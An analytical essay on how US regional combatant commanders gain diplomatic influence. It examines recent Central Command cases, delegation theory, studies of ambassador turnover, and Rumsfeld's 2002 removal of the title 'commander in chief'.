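Central Command was most successful at obtaining forces. It got them under both a general who pressed hard for them and an admiral who rarely saw the President, which supports Saab's view that the post mattered more than who held it. The competing explanation is that Trump cared about Iran and would have sent the ships whoever held the command. Paparo's experience supports this explanation, because he also headed a large and important region but had to give up ships because the war was elsewhere.

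The Houthi campaign is better evidence of how much depends on the President. Kurilla held the same post and wanted much the same thing in 2024 and 2025. Biden turned him down, and Trump agreed until he lost patience.

Personality seems to have affected access more than results. Kurilla met Trump more often than most generals did, and Cooper worked through other people, but Cooper's advice on Hormuz still reached the White House. Two changes unrelated to Cooper's personality complicate the comparison, because either could alter how much a president listens to a commander. Trump cut the National Security Council staff in 2025, which left fewer experts shaping Iran policy and bypassed the usual planning between departments, according to Ynet's *How Trump’s gutted White House war room shaped the Iran showdown* (2026). Cooper also took over a command that would soon be fighting a long war with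 dwindling stocks of missiles.

### Why winning is not the same as influence

A commander who gets what he asks for may just agree with the President. Suppose the President accepts nine of one commander's ten recommendations, but would have made the same choice in eight of those nine cases anyway. A second commander argues against the President's inclinations ten times and succeeds three times. Newspapers would probably call the first commander powerful because he succeeded more often, but he changed only one decision, while the second changed three.

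Measuring a commander's influence requires knowing what the President would have done without the advice. The best evidence of this is for the July pause, because people around Trump reported which way he was leaning beforehand. But several advisers spoke to him in the same few days, and their effects cannot be separated. For most of the other decisions, there is no record of what the President thought before he heard from the commander.

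Commanders also adjust their advice to what they expect civilians to accept. The political scientist Carl Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. A commander who has watched Hegseth remove other officers may avoid proposing anything Hegseth would dislike, and he will then appear to win every time. Civilians do the same. If Colby concluded that Hegseth would always back Kurilla, he had little reason to argue over the next aircraft carrier, and his deference would leave no dispute to record.

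Some important choices never turn into disputes because they look like technical military matters. At the start of the 2026 war, American forces attacked Iran's missiles, drones and larger ships before dealing with the threat to the Strait of Hormuz. According to The Jerusalem Post, Cooper would argue that the strait had to wait until those threats were gone, which planners expected to take at least a month. General Kenneth McKenzie, who had headed Central Command before Kurilla, suggested alternatives, including seizing Kharg Island. Iran closed the strait, which shook the world economy. In *The Real Architect of the Iran Mess* (2026), the journalist Ken Klippenstein blames Cooper for this and for the rise in petrol prices. He goes too far, because Trump chose the war and limited the options by not wanting to lose marines or cripple Iran's civilian economy. But the order in which Central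 Command attacked its targets may have affected American foreign policy more than anything in the table, and no civilian is known to have opposed it at the time.

Most of what is known about Kurilla and Cooper comes from unnamed people who often have a stake in the disputes they describe to reporters. An official who lost an argument to Kurilla could excuse the defeat by describing him as unstoppable, and Kurilla's admirers had their own reasons to say the same.

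The Defense Department keeps one good record of disagreement, the Secretary of Defense Orders Book. Each edition, produced about twice a month, sets out where forces will go and notes which commanders and service chiefs objected. Paparo's objection in August 2026 appeared in one of them. A full set would show how often each commander got forces over the objections of others, and whether Kurilla really did better than the generals before him. But the books are classified, and because they deal with the allocation of forces, they probably don't show whether an ambassador objected to a commander's visit or exercise.

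## Explanations and the studies that test them

The record of Kurilla and Cooper leaves it unclear whether a commander's success in Washington comes from his post, his region or the President. The source of commanders' influence abroad is just as unclear, and people have offered four main explanations.

The simplest explanation for commanders' influence is that they use force and are present where they might use it. A government that fears an attack has good reason to cultivate the officer who directs the nearest American aircraft. Another explanation is that a commander covers a whole region and has spare resources, so he can move a ship or a training team from one country to the next, while an ambassador would have to ask Washington. Some critics blame weak civilian rivals, meaning an underfunded State Department, empty embassies and politicians who are afraid of generals. Presidents may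 also have delegated diplomatic work to commanders because they found them useful.

Butler asked whether the military's advantage came from its budget and staff or from its regional organisation. An assistant secretary of state may have to work through 40 or more ambassadors, each protective of his own authority, while a commander can give orders to his forces in all those countries.

Each explanation predicts something different:

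| Explanation | When commanders should have most influence | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| They use force | During a war or the threat of one | Commanders in quiet regions have just as much |
| They have a region and resources | When they have more to offer than the embassies | Influence stays the same when the resources shrink |
| Civilian rivals are weak | When embassies are vacant or diplomats lack support | Commanders gain nothing from a vacancy |
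| Presidents delegate | When the President wants commanders to act as diplomats | Commanders keep the role under presidents who oppose it |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A president may turn to a commander because the embassy is weak, and the commander may be useful only because he has ships nearby. The most informative cases are therefore those in which the explanations predict different outcomes, such as a rich command in a peaceful region, or a president who wants the military to do less.

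### Delegation theory

Social scientists study delegation with principal-agent theory, in which a principal gives a task to an agent who knows more about the work and may want something different. A homeowner who hires a builder has this problem because she cannot watch him all day and might not recognise poor work.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, applied the theory to soldiers in *Armed Servants* (2003), treating civilians as the principals and officers as the agents. In his account, officers deciding whether to obey consider whether civilians are likely to catch and punish them if they don't. The theory calls doing what the principal wants "working" and failing to do it "shirking". A commander who works hard but promises a foreign army something that Washington has not approved is still shirking in this sense.

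In a simplified version of the theory, a commander shirks if

*G* > *p* × *q* × *C*

where *G* is what he gains by it, *p* is the chance that his superiors find out, *q* is the chance that they punish him if they do, and *C* is what the punishment would cost him. Suppose he values an unauthorised promise at 10 and a punishment would cost him 40. If his superiors have a 30% chance of finding out and would punish him half the time, the expected punishment is 0.3 × 0.5 × 40, or 6. He makes the promise. Now suppose an alert ambassador reports his meetings to Washington, which raises the chance of discovery to 80%. The expected punishment rises to 16, and he keeps quiet.

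So an ambassador can restrain a commander by watching him, even without authority over him. An embassy without an ambassador would make shirking safer for the commander, even if his own powers stayed the same.

Civilians also have to decide how closely to monitor the military. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the theory predicts that they will monitor less intrusively when monitoring is more burdensome. An officer can influence their decision by making himself easy to monitor. INSS's *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command* (2020) recounts that Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the 1983 invasion of Grenada, deliberately kept information flowing to Washington so that his superiors would leave the decisions to him. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs said afterwards that the President and the Defense Secretary had not interfered. Metcalf gained more freedom because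 he was "working" in Feaver's sense.

The calculation also depends on punishment. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, asked when civilians punish officers who defy them. They compared General Douglas MacArthur, whom Harry Truman dismissed during the Korean War, with Colin Powell, who kept his job as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff after helping to defeat Bill Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. They chose two cases of clear insubordination and derived their theory from them, so it still needs testing on others.

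Michael Desch proposed a rival to delegation theory in 1999, arguing that civilian control is weakest when a country faces little outside threat. ACCORD's *Agency Theory* compares the two theories. Desch's theory implies that war strengthens civilian control of commanders, whereas the explanation based on force implies that war makes commanders more powerful. Both can be true, because the first concerns commanders' relationship with their own government and the second concerns their relationships abroad. For example, Cooper had to guess what the White House wanted from his war, but foreign military chiefs came to Germany when he invited them.

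Feaver's theory treats the military largely as one agent. *Principled Agents* (2017) extends the theory to include the culture of each service. Service culture might help explain why Kurilla, an Army general, and Cooper, a Navy admiral, behaved differently in the same post, but two men are too few to separate its effect from that of temperament.

The theory's main limitation here is that it explains disobedience better than influence. A commander can have more influence than every ambassador in his region without shirking, if the President wants him to. Zinni, for example, followed his instructions when Washington sent him to Pakistan, and became more influential in doing so.

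### Did presidents choose this?

Dwight Eisenhower deliberately strengthened the commands in 1958, when he took the heads of the services out of the operational chain of command and gave the combatant commands the job of leading American forces in war. In *Defense reorganization for unity*, a dissertation on that decision, Gventer (2019) argues that he made it because he had found himself competing with the services. Neither that decision nor the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986 was aimed at ambassadors, yet Hansen judged that the State Department lost more influence from the Act than the service chiefs did. If so, presidents and Congress meant to make commanders powerful, but the commanders' power over diplomacy was a side effect.

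Later leaders had chances to reverse that effect and mostly did not. *ABD Ulusal Güvenlik Stratejisinin Küresel Uygulayıcıları*, an article in the Turkish journal *Güvenlik Stratejileri*, notes proposals to give the commands' diplomatic work to civilian bodies. It concludes that American decision-makers have preferred the regional commands because they offer unity of command, simple management and economy. But busy presidents may have left the arrangement in place without considering the alternative.

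In his dissertation at American University, Ian Campbell tested whether a president's beliefs about the proper use of the military affect the daily work of the regional commands. According to Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, he compared Southern Command and Pacific Command under Clinton, George W. Bush and Obama, using congressional testimony, military reports and more than 30 interviews with senior officials who had served in those years.

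Each president came in with his own views on the military's role and set policy accordingly, but Campbell found that this did not reliably change what the commands did. Presidents' beliefs had more effect where there was already a conventional military threat, as in Korea. In regions that got less of the president's attention, the commands tended to carry on as before. Some presidents also changed their beliefs abruptly after an outside shock, so a command that changed course then could have been responding to the shock as much as to the president.

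This fits poorly with the view that presidents simply delegate, which implies that the commands' diplomatic work should have grown and shrunk with the wishes of each administration. It also gives little support to the idea that commanders' independence comes from force, because the commands followed their own habits most where the threat of war was lowest. Desch's theory would predict roughly this pattern if it applied to regions as well as to whole countries.

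Campbell thought much of the academic writing on the subject was exaggerated because it did not match what he had seen in the Pacific. He insisted that presidents still have the authority to direct the military and that their beliefs matter, and he did not conclude that the commands had taken over foreign policy. A command that keeps running the same exercises under three presidents is hard to redirect but not necessarily powerful.

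His comparison has only six combinations of command and president. Regions with a serious threat also tend to get more presidential attention, more forces and more reporters, so it is hard to tell which of these factors makes a president's beliefs matter. The officials he interviewed had reputations to protect. Still, he compared the same commands under different presidents, which Priest had not done.

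Obama's attempt to move forces to the Pacific fits the pattern. He announced the shift publicly, and China was an obvious potential opponent in the region. Even so, Bolton (2023) set out in *Half-Pivot* to explain why the Pentagon could not carry it through. Bolton, an Army officer and historian, opens with a remark by the diplomat Zalmay Khalilzad that policymakers tend to live within constraints "rather than challenging them".

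McPhilamy (2025), in *Control of Command*, a dissertation at Notre Dame that Desch supervised, looked for differences between the commands themselves. He argued that Goldwater-Nichols had in effect created two militaries, one that prepares forces and one that uses them, and that theories of civilian control had ignored the difference. His own theory says that civilian control over a command depends on whether its organisation is civilianised or militarised, and on whether outsiders can see its main task:

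| | Transparent task | Opaque task |
|---|---|---|
| Civilianised command | Strong civilian control | Tension, with civilians ahead |
| Militarised command | Tension, with the military ahead | Weak civilian control |

In the two mixed cases, the command's organisation determines who prevails. McPhilamy's theory therefore gives more weight to the people in a headquarters than to how visible its actions are, whereas a simple version of delegation theory would stress visibility.

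McPhilamy traced decisions in the Balkan interventions and in Plan Colombia, the American programme against drugs and insurgents in Colombia. These operations involved European, Southern and Special Operations Commands, and he found all four outcomes. With so few cases, there is very little evidence for each box in the table, and a researcher who already knows how an operation turned out may find it easier to call the task opaque. His study also examines Washington's control over the commanders rather than their influence over foreign governments.

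### What happens when the ambassador leaves

*The Erosion of Civilian Control of the Military in the United States* (2002), by the historian Richard Kohn, is one of the strongest statements of the view that civilians lost influence through their own weakness. Kohn wrote that regional commanders had "effectively displaced American ambassadors and the State Department" as the main instruments of foreign policy, particularly in the Pacific, the Middle East and Central Asia. In his account, Clinton's early defeat over gay service members convinced the administration that no military issue was worth a fight. Commanders' testimony could then sway Congress, especially when the opposition party controlled it.

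Kohn traced the decline in civilian control to before the Vietnam War and did not blame Clinton alone. He also described how officers can get their way without disobeying, by framing the options, predicting terrible consequences, leaking to the press or going to friends in Congress. But most of his examples concern the chairman and the service chiefs in Washington, and he offers little evidence about ambassadors. He writes that during the Kosovo war the President was "virtually divorced" from his commander, Clark, because relations between civilians and the military had become so bad. Clark's civilian superiors were weak, by Kohn's account, but even so he did not gain much influence over them.

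Many officers also saw diplomats as weak. In *The Case for Strengthening the Department of State*, Caudill, Leonard and Thresher (2008) found that Congress, the Defense Department and even some people at State did not consider the State Department equal to the combatant commands in influence or leadership. All three were serving in the military and studying at the Joint Forces Staff College, and they wanted State to take the lead. Their essay is evidence about the State Department's reputation, which can itself reduce an ambassador's influence if other agencies stop listening to him.

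A direct test would compare countries that have an ambassador with similar countries that don't. But presidents do not leave embassies empty at random. A president who expects a confrontation may withdraw an ambassador or rush to fill a post. Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, avoided this problem by using the State Department's rotation system. American ambassadors normally serve for about three years, so if one arrived in 2000, the post is more likely to change hands in 2003, whatever relations with the country are like by then. Malis could therefore use arrivals three years earlier to isolate the changes of ambassador that happened only because of the rotation schedule.

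His data cover countries with normal diplomatic relations with the United States from 1960 to 2014, or to 2010 for disputes. He counted a turnover in any year when a post was vacant for a time. He counted a dispute when one state threatened, displayed or used military force against the other, short of war.

An ambassador's arrival made a turnover three years later about 25 percentage points more likely, and a new dispute in that later year about 0.6 points more likely. Not every arrival leads to a turnover on schedule, so Malis in effect divided the second figure by the first to estimate the effect of a turnover itself. He found that a turnover made a new dispute 2.2 points more likely and, by the same method, that it cut American exports to the country by about 10%. Simple comparisons that didn't use the rotation schedule gave smaller effects, of 0.9 points for disputes and 2.3% for exports.

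An increase of 2.2 points is large, because new disputes began in only about 1.4% of the cases Malis studied. But the estimate is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 4.4 points, and the sample has only 86 cases in which a dispute began. Malis also found that the effects appeared in the year when an ambassador was due to leave, and not in the year before or after. That timing would be a strange coincidence if something other than the rotation were causing the effects.

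Malis argues that an ambassador cares more than anyone else in the government about good relations with one country, and that a chargé d'affaires, who temporarily replaces an ambassador, has less power to act on that concern. After al-Qaeda bombed the destroyer USS Cole in Yemen in 2000, Ambassador Barbara Bodine thought there were too many FBI investigators and that they were too heavily armed. She eventually used her power over country clearance to keep their chief, John O'Neill, out of Yemen. Malis speculates that a chargé d'affaires would have had the same legal power but would not have used it.

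His best example of a dispute is the one over Pacific salmon. In 1994 Canada was angry that Americans were catching too many, and the American ambassador, James Blanchard, persuaded the White House to limit the catch. He left in the spring of 1996, and the post stayed vacant into the next year. In May 1997 the Canadian coast guard began seizing American fishing boats. The two countries had four such disputes between 1979 and 1997, and three of them coincided with a change of American ambassador.

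Malis measures the influence of diplomats, not commanders. He shows that something goes wrong when an ambassador leaves, but the people who gain influence could be in the White House, Congress or another department. The salmon dispute, for example, could have happened without any regional commander's involvement. His results count against the strongest form of Kohn's claim, because if the military had displaced an ambassador, that ambassador's departure should not matter. Because Malis pools several decades, he cannot show whether ambassadors mattered less after the 1990s than before.

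Researchers could also use the rotation schedule to test whether regional commanders gain influence when diplomats are weak. They could check whether commanders visit a country more often, or win approval for more exercises there, in the years when its ambassador is due to leave.

### Region, resources and force

In *Military Diplomacy* (2006), Willard, an Army major, argues that region and resources explain commanders' influence. He studied Pacific Command and identified four advantages: the commander's authority over everyone who carries out a programme, a large staff trained to plan, a network of people who deal with foreign officials at many levels, and more resources than any civilian agency. He deliberately left out wars. His opening example is a 2001 conference in Kuala Lumpur of army leaders from 33 countries. The US Army in the Pacific runs the conference every year to build friendships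 between officers who may one day lead their armies.

None of the four advantages depends on a war, so Willard shows how a commander could gain influence in peacetime. But he does not measure how much influence a commander gains, or compare Pacific Command with an embassy or a poorer command. He had also taken part in this kind of diplomacy and set out to show that it was essential.

An ambassador can sometimes use the military's resources for his own purposes. In the early 1990s, John Wolf, the US ambassador to Malaysia, wanted its government to buy American fighter jets rather than Russian ones. He took the defence minister to a US aircraft carrier to see the jets in action and brought in officials from the Defense Department's arms sales agency. Within a year, Malaysia signed a $750 million deal, as Malis recounts.

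*America's Viceroys* (2004), edited by Derek Reveron, places commanders from several regions in historical context, describes their roles in making policy, and includes chapters on individual commands. Its main cases include Kosovo, Colombia and the Middle East. According to Hansen, many people in the government had come to see the commanders as "policy entrepreneurs", people who promote new policies and build support for them rather than only carrying out a president's wishes. Blair's "security communities" would be an example. Zinni, one of the commanders the book describes, praised it as accurate. Like Priest's reporting, though, studies of prominent commanders are better evidence of what the post allows than of what a typical holder does with it.

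Carnes Lord's *Proconsuls* (2012) traces proconsular leadership from Rome through the British Empire to the American occupations of Cuba, the Philippines, Germany and Japan, and then to Vietnam, the Balkans, Iraq and Afghanistan. Lord thinks that, at its best, this leadership becomes statesmanship.

The Romans created the post of proconsul for convenience. In 327 BC the consul Quintus Publilius Philo was besieging Naples when his year in office ran out, and the assembly let him continue "in place of a consul", or *pro consule*, so that the army would not lose its general during the siege. Three centuries later, proconsuls with armies had helped to destroy the Republic. As Lord recounts in *Roman Origins* (2012), a chapter of the book, the first emperor, Augustus, kept the title but took away the troops, and the proconsuls became mainly administrators. This suggests that command of forces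 was essential to their power, although losing the troops was not the only change, since Augustus also took power for himself in many other ways.

British history is evidence against the idea that closer monitoring restrains agents. The telegraph cut the time needed to reach distant officials from months or weeks to hours, yet Lord (2012), in *On Proconsular Leadership*, points out that Britain's most independent proconsuls served after its introduction. Lord Cromer dominated Egypt, and Arthur Balfour complained that Lord Curzon ran India almost as a separate state. Even with the telegraph, Balfour found it hard to overrule a prestigious official who knew the country far better than he did.

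Lord sees similar limits in modern Washington. Leaders have too little time to follow every problem, decisions often stay open to challenge after the President has made them, and officials can appeal to Congress. Leaders also avoid punishing senior officers because doing so can damage them politically. MacArthur made that danger much greater by letting Truman's side worry that he might run for president. Lord wrote before Hegseth's many dismissals. If Feaver is right, those dismissals should have made today's commanders more careful.

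Lord disagrees with critics who fear ambitious generals. He thinks the worst American proconsuls were two civilians: Henry Cabot Lodge, ambassador in Vietnam in the 1960s, and Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation of Iraq in 2003 and 2004. In his view, good officers learn political work more easily than civilians learn to handle war. But Lodge and Bremer both had exceptionally difficult jobs, and two failures don't establish a rule. Lord also picked people who had made a difference, so his book cannot show how many officers in similar posts had little influence.

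Only some of his proconsuls, including MacArthur, Clark and Petraeus, headed regional commands. Several of the others governed an occupied country or ran a war in one. They had more power over that country than Blair or Zinni had over any country in their regions, because they controlled its police, money or government, or had a large army inside it.

### Four kinds of actor

Comparing the services, the worldwide commands, the regional commands and the ambassadors can help separate the influence that comes from using force from the influence that comes from having a standing role in a place. This comparison is reasoning from the cases, not a published result.

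| Actor | Directs forces in operations | Standing role abroad | Apparent influence on foreign governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services, such as the Army and Navy | No | None of their own | Mostly through contacts with foreign services |
| Worldwide commands, such as Special Operations Command | Yes | None tied to one region | Limited, though some can bypass embassies |
| Regional commands | Yes | A whole region | Regular access to presidents and ministers |
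| Ambassadors | No | One country | Frequent access, and a measurable effect on disputes and trade |

Owning forces is not enough to give a service diplomatic influence, because the regional commander decides where the Navy's ships go. Before the combatant commands existed, the Navy made that decision itself. From 1907 to 1909 it sent a fleet of battleships, the Great White Fleet, around the world, which Willard treats as an early success of military diplomacy. When the services lost control over where their ships went, they also lost most of their say over diplomatic port visits.

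The worldwide commands also direct forces, and Strategic Command is responsible for the most destructive US weapons, but critics found proconsuls in the regional commands. They may have missed others in the worldwide commands, since much of what those commands do is secret. Still, a foreign president who wants a radar or a joint exercise has little reason to contact Strategic Command.

Special Operations Command is the hardest case. The ambassador who told Senate staff that foreign officials were following the money was losing influence partly to special operations forces. This suggests that using force, with money behind it, can bring some influence without a regional headquarters. But those forces normally work for the regional commander, so part of that influence probably went to him. A secret team can also avoid an embassy's supervision without gaining influence with the host government,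 because secrecy makes it harder to build a friendship with a foreign minister.

Ambassadors have the opposite combination, a standing role and no forces. Malis's results show that they still matter, so influence abroad does not require using force. Judging by the worldwide commands, using force does not seem to be enough on its own either. A standing role appears to matter more, because foreign leaders know whom to call and expect the same office to be there next year.

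A proconsul does not need a regional command. Petraeus had great influence in Iraq before he headed Central Command, as did General Lucius Clay in occupied Germany. Both countries depended heavily on an American army. A regional command helps a commander gain influence in peacetime, when no single country needs him that much but he can offer something to all of them.

The four kinds of actor also differ in rank, budget, secrecy and legal authority, any of which could explain some of the contrast. A cleaner test would change one feature at a time. For example, when the Central Asian republics moved from European Command to Central Command, they came under a different commander but kept the same US embassies. Records of visits and aid before and after the move could show how much depended on the command, although the comparison would have to account for the growing concern about terrorism.

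### When using a capability brings power

These cases suggest some conditions under which people who use a capability gain power beyond their remit, though some of these inferences are better supported than others.

A commander gains influence only if outsiders keep wanting something the commander can give or withhold. A single rescue earns gratitude, but a yearly exercise or a continuing threat gives a government a reason to stay on good terms. The commander also needs some choice over who gets the help. If Washington decides every ship visit, a foreign president will lobby Washington, and the commander will merely relay its decisions. Commanders could make such choices about many exercises and training programmes, but not about whether to attack Iran.

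Superiors must also find it hard to judge the official's work or have something to lose by overruling him. The British case suggests that expertise matters more here than slow communications. A defence secretary can telephone a commander but may not know whether a port in Oman is essential. The secretary can still take away the commander's post, as happened to Fallon and Clark, so this kind of power lasts only as long as superiors tolerate it.

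Weak rivals probably help regional commanders gain influence, though the evidence is less direct. Malis shows that diplomacy suffers when an ambassador leaves, but nobody has shown that the regional commander benefits. A rival can also be strong in some matters and weak in others, as Crocker was in Iraq.

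## Rumsfeld's 2002 ban on the title "commander in chief"

In October 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld took away the title "commander in chief", which regional commanders had shared with the President. The title could have added to a commander's influence abroad if foreign leaders took it as a sign that he was close to the President. The commanders kept their forces and regions, so the change offers a rough test of whether the title had given them any power.

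### How officers came to hold the title

American admirals used the title before there were any regional commands. When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Admiral Husband Kimmel was commander in chief of both the U.S. Fleet and the Pacific Fleet, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Admiral Ernest J. King*. Admiral Ernest King took over the U.S. Fleet at the end of the month. He disliked the post's abbreviation, CinCUS, because it sounded like "sink us", and he accepted the job on condition that it be changed to CominCh, according to Defense Media Network. Both men held the title, but King soon had far more power because President Franklin Roosevelt made him directly responsible to the White House and because, in March 1942, he also became Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer.

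Many, but not all, of the officers who ran the Second World War held the title. *History of the Unified Command Plan, 1946–2012*, an official history (Drea, Cole and colleagues, 2013), lists Douglas MacArthur and Chester Nimitz as commanders in chief of the Army's and Navy's forces in the Pacific. Dwight Eisenhower, who commanded all American forces in Europe after Germany's surrender, had the title "Commanding General" instead.

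In December 1946 Harry Truman approved the first worldwide plan for unified commands, which gave their heads the title "commander in chief". The new title in Europe, CINCEUR, was in effect another name for the post Eisenhower had held. The title did not protect its holders from the President. Truman dismissed MacArthur in 1951 while MacArthur was commander in chief in the Far East.

### The memorandum and its drafts

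The Defense Department had begun to drop the title before Rumsfeld banned it. The press release that announced a new command plan in April 2002, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Unified Command Plan* (2002), already used "combatant commanders". On 17 June Rumsfeld's office sent a draft order on the title to six senior officials, none of them a regional commander, and gave them two days to respond.

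*The Title "Commander in Chief"* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2002), a file published by Rumsfeld's archive, contains the June request and a legal opinion by William Haynes, the department's general counsel. The under secretary for personnel had thought that the President might need to make the change himself, because by law he designates the most senior military posts. Haynes disagreed. Title 10 used only "commander" for these officers, so he considered "in chief" "merely honorific". He wrote that "a change in title would not alter the position", and that the Secretary could decide how people in his department addressed his subordinates.

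Haynes was more cautious about three international commands: the air defence command that the United States shares with Canada, and the United Nations Command and Combined Forces Command in South Korea. The agreements that set them up used "commander in chief", and Washington could not change a treaty's wording without its partners' consent. He suggested informing the partners and perhaps letting the three commanders keep the old title abroad for a while, but Rumsfeld's final order made no such exception.

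On 24 October 2002, Rumsfeld ordered that the title "commander in chief" refer only to the President and that no military officer use the acronym CINC. The heads of nine combatant commands and the three international commands each became "Commander". To avoid extra cost to taxpayers, offices could use up their old stationery and replace their signs during regular maintenance.

General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had drafted the order. In his covering memo, he told Rumsfeld that the order would restrict the title to the President. He added that dropping the acronym would "preclude confusion", because CINC normally meant the head of a combatant command and sometimes a commander within one of the services. Myers wrote "none" under "coordination", the entry for offices that have reviewed a memo.

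An unused draft in the file also gave a constitutional reason, but Rumsfeld signed a shorter version that gave no reason. The same day, the Defense Department's news service published *"CINC" Is Sunk* (Garamone, 2002), which explained that America has only one commander in chief and quoted the Constitution: "The President shall be Commander in Chief of the Army and Navy".

### Why Rumsfeld did it

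The simplest explanation is that Rumsfeld was bringing military titles into line with the Constitution. The unused draft, Myers's covering memo and Garamone's report all support this, and the Hoover Institution's reviewer of Priest's book also believed the aim was to avoid confusion with the President. Haynes's opinion fits too, because he treated it as a matter of correct usage. President George W. Bush had already used "commander" in his latest command plan and in recent nominations to the Senate. But the Defense Department prepared the plan for him, so its wording may reflect Rumsfeld's preference more than Bush's.

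This explanation does not account for the timing. The Constitution had not changed, officers had held the title for more than sixty years, and Myers gave no example of anyone confusing a general with the President. One possible reason is that Northern Command had begun work on 1 October, with the United States as its region. Drea and colleagues write that during the planning, the Navy had worried about the workload of a "CINCAMERICA". An officer with such a title who commanded forces at home would have been easier to confuse with the President than one in Germany or Hawaii. But no document in Rumsfeld's file mentions this connection.

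Others saw the ban as a signal that civilians were in charge. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon's Biggest Fight May Come From Within*, published three months later, listed the ban among Rumsfeld's efforts to assert himself over the military. The newspaper had obtained a draft of his priorities for the coming months, which included reasserting civilian control at the top of the Pentagon. The article also noted that the commanders had grown used to building "diplomatic-style relationships" with foreign militaries on their own.

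The newspaper itself linked the ban to the commanders' diplomacy, without quoting Rumsfeld or an aide in support. It reported that Rumsfeld had told aides privately that the nation has only one commander in chief. Garamone gave the same reason publicly, so the private remark does not reveal a hidden motive. But Rumsfeld could have meant the ban both to correct the title and to remind the commanders who was in charge.

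Rumsfeld may still have been asserting civilian authority over the generals, even though Myers had a part in the order. Rumsfeld's office had circulated a draft four months before the order, so the idea may not have been Myers's. People in the Pentagon also disagreed about how well Myers stood up for the military under Rumsfeld, according to the Los Angeles Times' *General Ranked on Rumsfeld Campaign*. Myers's own draft shows that the country's most senior officer went along with the change, but not that the commanders welcomed it.

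Rumsfeld wanted more control over the commands. In the autumn of 2001 Stephen Cambone, one of his senior civilian aides, proposed merging the regional commands into three. Myers and the commanders objected that this would disrupt relationships with other countries, and the 2002 plan left the proposal out. But Rumsfeld refused to create another four-star post for Northern Command, and Myers promised him that other headquarters would cut their staffs by 15% to supply its personnel.

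Rumsfeld won a dispute over command boundaries in 2004. The Joint Chiefs had decided that Syria and Lebanon should stay under European Command, but Rumsfeld wanted to move them to Central Command to put pressure on Syria. He asked senior officials to reconsider. Two days later, without waiting for their reply and while Myers was abroad, he took Myers's deputy to the White House, and Bush ordered the transfer.

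The ban fits this pattern, but the regional commanders' diplomacy does not seem to have been Rumsfeld's main concern, since he aimed much of his effort at other officers. He suggested shorter terms for the service chiefs and undercut the Army's chief of staff, Eric Shinseki, by announcing his successor 15 months early. In Frontline's *Dana Priest*, a 2004 interview, Priest recalled General Hugh Shelton, Myers's predecessor, telling her that he was "shocked to be treated like a second-rate citizen". Rumsfeld said in 2006 that he had antagonised officers by modernising the military, for instance by cancelling the Army's Crusader howitzer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rumsfeld Links Generals' Flak to Resentment Over Shake-Ups*.

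Even if Rumsfeld meant to curb the commanders' diplomacy, he may not have been trying to help ambassadors. Senior State Department officials told the Los Angeles Times that Rumsfeld himself was "freelancing" in foreign policy. Any power he took from a commander could easily have stayed in his own office.

The surviving papers best support the constitutional explanation. But officials would probably have written much the same thing if the order had also been a rebuke, because "avoiding confusion" is a polite reason to give a general for taking away his title.

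### What the order changed

Official usage changed within weeks. A memo that Joint Forces Command faxed on 8 October 2002, among papers released by the U.S. Department of Defense (2002), came from its "Commander in Chief". In November, a columnist in Federal Computer Week's *Intercepts* (2002) described Defense Department speakers, from the service secretaries down, doing everything they could to avoid saying "CINC".

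The old title lasted longer in private use. The Hoover reviewer found in 2003 that officers and writers still often used "cincs". Rumsfeld (2003), who had banned the title, used it himself that September in a note to Myers. He wanted to make sure that "no Service, CINC, or others" announced troop rotations before the proposals were ready. He sent copies to the "Combatant Commanders".

| Part of the job | Effect of the order |
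|---|---|
| Official title | "Commander in Chief, U.S. Pacific Command" became "Commander, U.S. Pacific Command" |
| Letters, signs and stationery | New wording, once the old stock ran out |
| Forms of address | Officials avoided "CINC" in public, but many still used it out of habit |
| Legal powers | None |
| Forces and budgets | None |
| Regions | None; Bush had changed these separately |
| Access to foreign leaders | No new restrictions |

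At least one commander's territory grew in 2002, the year Rumsfeld banned the title "commander in chief." Bush's plan that year gave the head of European Command responsibility for Russia and for Atlantic waters that had belonged to Joint Forces Command.

Later civilian leaders used rules about money to try to change the commands' power. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Services Meet the Warlords* describes Pentagon plans to shift the balance between the combatant commands and the services. The changes could have let leaders give up a fighter wing to pay for infantry brigades, and the services worried that wartime commanders would neglect future needs. The prospect of the commanders influencing spending alarmed the services even though the commanders had no grand title.

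### Did the title matter?

Nobody seems to have found a change in how commanders behaved or how foreign leaders treated them after the ban. In her 2004 interview, Priest still attributed their prominence to their resources and to requests from Washington and foreign governments, none of which depended on the title. Cooper had no trouble gathering foreign military chiefs without it.

This does not prove that the title was worthless, because the ban came a year after American forces entered Afghanistan and five months before they invaded Iraq. The wars gave foreign governments new reasons to talk to commanders, and the number of military staff at embassies was also growing. Suppose a commander met foreign leaders 40 times in the year before the ban and 55 times in the year after. If the wars alone would have raised the number to 60, losing the title meant five fewer meetings, but if they would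 have raised it to 55, losing the title had no effect. The totals are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which is true.

Rumsfeld took the title from all the commanders on the same day, so researchers can't deal with this in the usual way, by comparing commanders who lost the title with others who kept it. If he had followed Haynes's suggestion about the international commands, a few officers would have kept the title abroad for a time, allowing at least a small comparison.

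The ban could also have worked as a warning. In the earlier example based on Feaver's theory, a commander made an unauthorised promise because it was worth 10 to him and the expected punishment was only 6. If the ban had convinced him that Rumsfeld would punish him nine times out of ten when caught, instead of half the time, the expected punishment would have risen to 10.8 and he would have held back, even though his powers were the same. But Rumsfeld's treatment of Shinseki gave officers a much clearer warning, so any new caution among the commanders could have come from that instead.

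Comparing posts with and without the title gives better evidence, because it does not depend on what happened after October 2002. The head of Transportation Command was a commander in chief too, but critics did not call him a proconsul. Without the title, Eisenhower ran the American forces in Europe and Petraeus had great influence in Iraq. The title was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for influence, although it could still have helped a little.

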